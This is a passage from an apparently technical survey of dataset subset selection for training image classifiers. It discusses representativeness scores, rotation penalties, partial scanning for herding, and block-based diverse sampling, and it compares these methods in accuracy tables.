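Kiaer, the Norwegian pioneer of sampling, compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a large one with the same contents throughout. Chasalow and Levy call this the "universal representativeness ideal", in which a sample matches the population on every variable at once. They explain that it is impossible because nobody can check every variable, and the sample would also have to match every combination of variables. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have 1,048,576 combinations, so a subset of 10,000 images cannot include them all. When representativeness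 is measured in an embedding, the choice of embedding determines which variables are compared.

The pool may also be the wrong population to match. In one of Hindel and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to learn ten tasks from five demonstrations of each, plus a tenth of a separate collection of demonstrations. When they chose the extra demonstrations to match that collection's distribution, the robot succeeded in 19.0% of attempts, about the same as the 18.3% with the whole collection. Choosing the demonstrations most similar to those for the ten target tasks raised success to 27.3%. Results varied by about nine points between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

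### Counting features instead of pairs

The feature-based definition of Zhou and colleagues needs only one pass over the pool and no comparisons between images. They find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few active units chosen from a large set. Each unit serves as a feature, and an image has the feature if the unit is active. The representativeness score is

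Rep(i) = the sum, over the common features that image i has, of 1/cⱼ

where cⱼ is the number of classes in which feature j appears. Suppose that "outdoors" appears in ten classes and "fur" in two. An image with both scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The division by cⱼ keeps features found everywhere from dominating, but it requires class labels.

Like typicality, Rep(i) belongs to one image at a time, so the top scorers can be redundant. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by rotating the subset. Before each training pass, they subtract a penalty from every image's score,

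penalty = λ log(1 + the number of times the image has been chosen)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ equals the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, an image that has been chosen twice cannot rank above one that has never been chosen. A second score rewards rare features, and its weight grows as training goes on.

They removed the parts one at a time with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

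| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 79.1% |
| Without the representativeness score | 78.1% |
| Without the rare-feature score | 77.2% |
| Without the rotation penalty | 76.4% |
| Rotation penalty only | 78.1% |

Removing the rotation penalty lowered accuracy the most, and using that penalty alone came within a point of the full method. A rule that always prefers the least-used images eventually trains on the whole pool about equally, whichever images it picks on any one pass. The feature scores seem to add a little more accuracy, but each result is a single figure with no stated margin of error.

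### Scanning part of the pool

Measuring the pool from a sample takes less compute. Nearly all of herding's selection time is spent training a network and embedding the pool, so Liu and Han tried to reduce that work on Tiny ImageNet by training the network on a random part of each class and choosing images only from that part.

Scanning half of the data kept 92% of herding's gain over random selection for a 5% subset and 73% for a 10% subset. Scanning one-fifth of the data instead of all of it cut the average selection time for the 10% subset from 3,876 seconds to 841 seconds. Selection times on CIFAR-10 fell in nearly the same proportion.

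So much of the gain probably remained because each class of Tiny ImageNet has 500 images, and the average of 250 of them is usually close to the class average. But herding also needs good candidates to choose from. A 10% subset takes 50 images per class, or one in five of the 250 scanned, which leaves less choice than a 5% subset and may be why more of the gain was lost at 10%.

The main risk of scanning only part of a class is missing rare examples. If a class has a group of five unusual images, a random scan of half the class misses all five about 3% of the time, and a scan of one-fifth misses them about a third of the time. Liu and Han measured only average accuracy, and they tested partial scanning only with herding.

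### Diverse subsets with equal chances

Schuller and Ganacim (2026), in *Dataset Pruning from First Principles*, kept the equal chances of a random draw while making the chosen examples more diverse. Their method needs no labels:

1. Divide the whole pool into blocks of the size of the subset.
2. Pick two examples from different blocks at random and consider swapping them. Keep the swap if it lowers the total, within the blocks, of 1/(distance + 0.01), which is large when two examples in the same block are close together.
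3. Repeat step 2 millions of times.
4. Choose one of the blocks at random.

Every example belongs to exactly one block, so each has the same chance of selection, and the average gradient is unbiased. Schuller and Ganacim derive the rule from the goal of estimating averages over the pool, such as the average loss, as precisely as possible without knowing in advance how the loss varies across the embedding.

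In the 100-point pool, the best division into pairs has 48 pairs of (0, 4), one of (−20, 4) and one of (0, 10). A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on a (0, 4) pair has 100% accuracy, and one trained on either of the other two pairs has 51%. Choosing one pair at random therefore gives 98% accuracy on average, compared with 74.3% for two points drawn at random. The two outliers still have the same chance of selection as any other point, but they are never selected together.

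On real images the gain over random selection was much smaller.

| Dataset and share kept | Random | Schuller and Ganacim | Herding | K-center greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 30.63% | 31.30% | 24.65% | 28.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 63.22% | 63.84% | 56.66% | 60.19% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 90.49% | 90.59% | 90.61% | 91.03% |
| MNIST, 0.5% | 86.39% | 88.44% | 64.25% | 68.93% |
| MNIST, 5% | 98.20% | 98.34% | 98.22% | 98.96% |

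Their method was the only one to match or beat random selection at every budget on four datasets, including a set of film reviews. K-center greedy overtook it on CIFAR-10 and MNIST once there were enough labels. Herding did much worse than in Liu and Han's tests, although both studies used corrected code. Schuller and Ganacim did not select equally from each class, because that requires labels, and a subset that matches only the pool's overall average may have unbalanced classes. The embeddings for CIFAR-10 and MNIST came from a network trained on all the labels, so selection was entirely label-free only for the film reviews and portraits.

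Their main algorithm calculates the distance between every two examples in advance, so it scales poorly to large pools, as Facility-Location does. A faster version converts each embedding into a long string of bits and keeps a running count of the bits in each block, so it can calculate an example's total distance to a block without comparing the example with each member. This version chose subsets from 4.2 million embeddings in 153 seconds on one graphics processor, while herding and k-center greedy could handle at most 262,144 within five minutes. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was within half a point of the slower version's at every budget.
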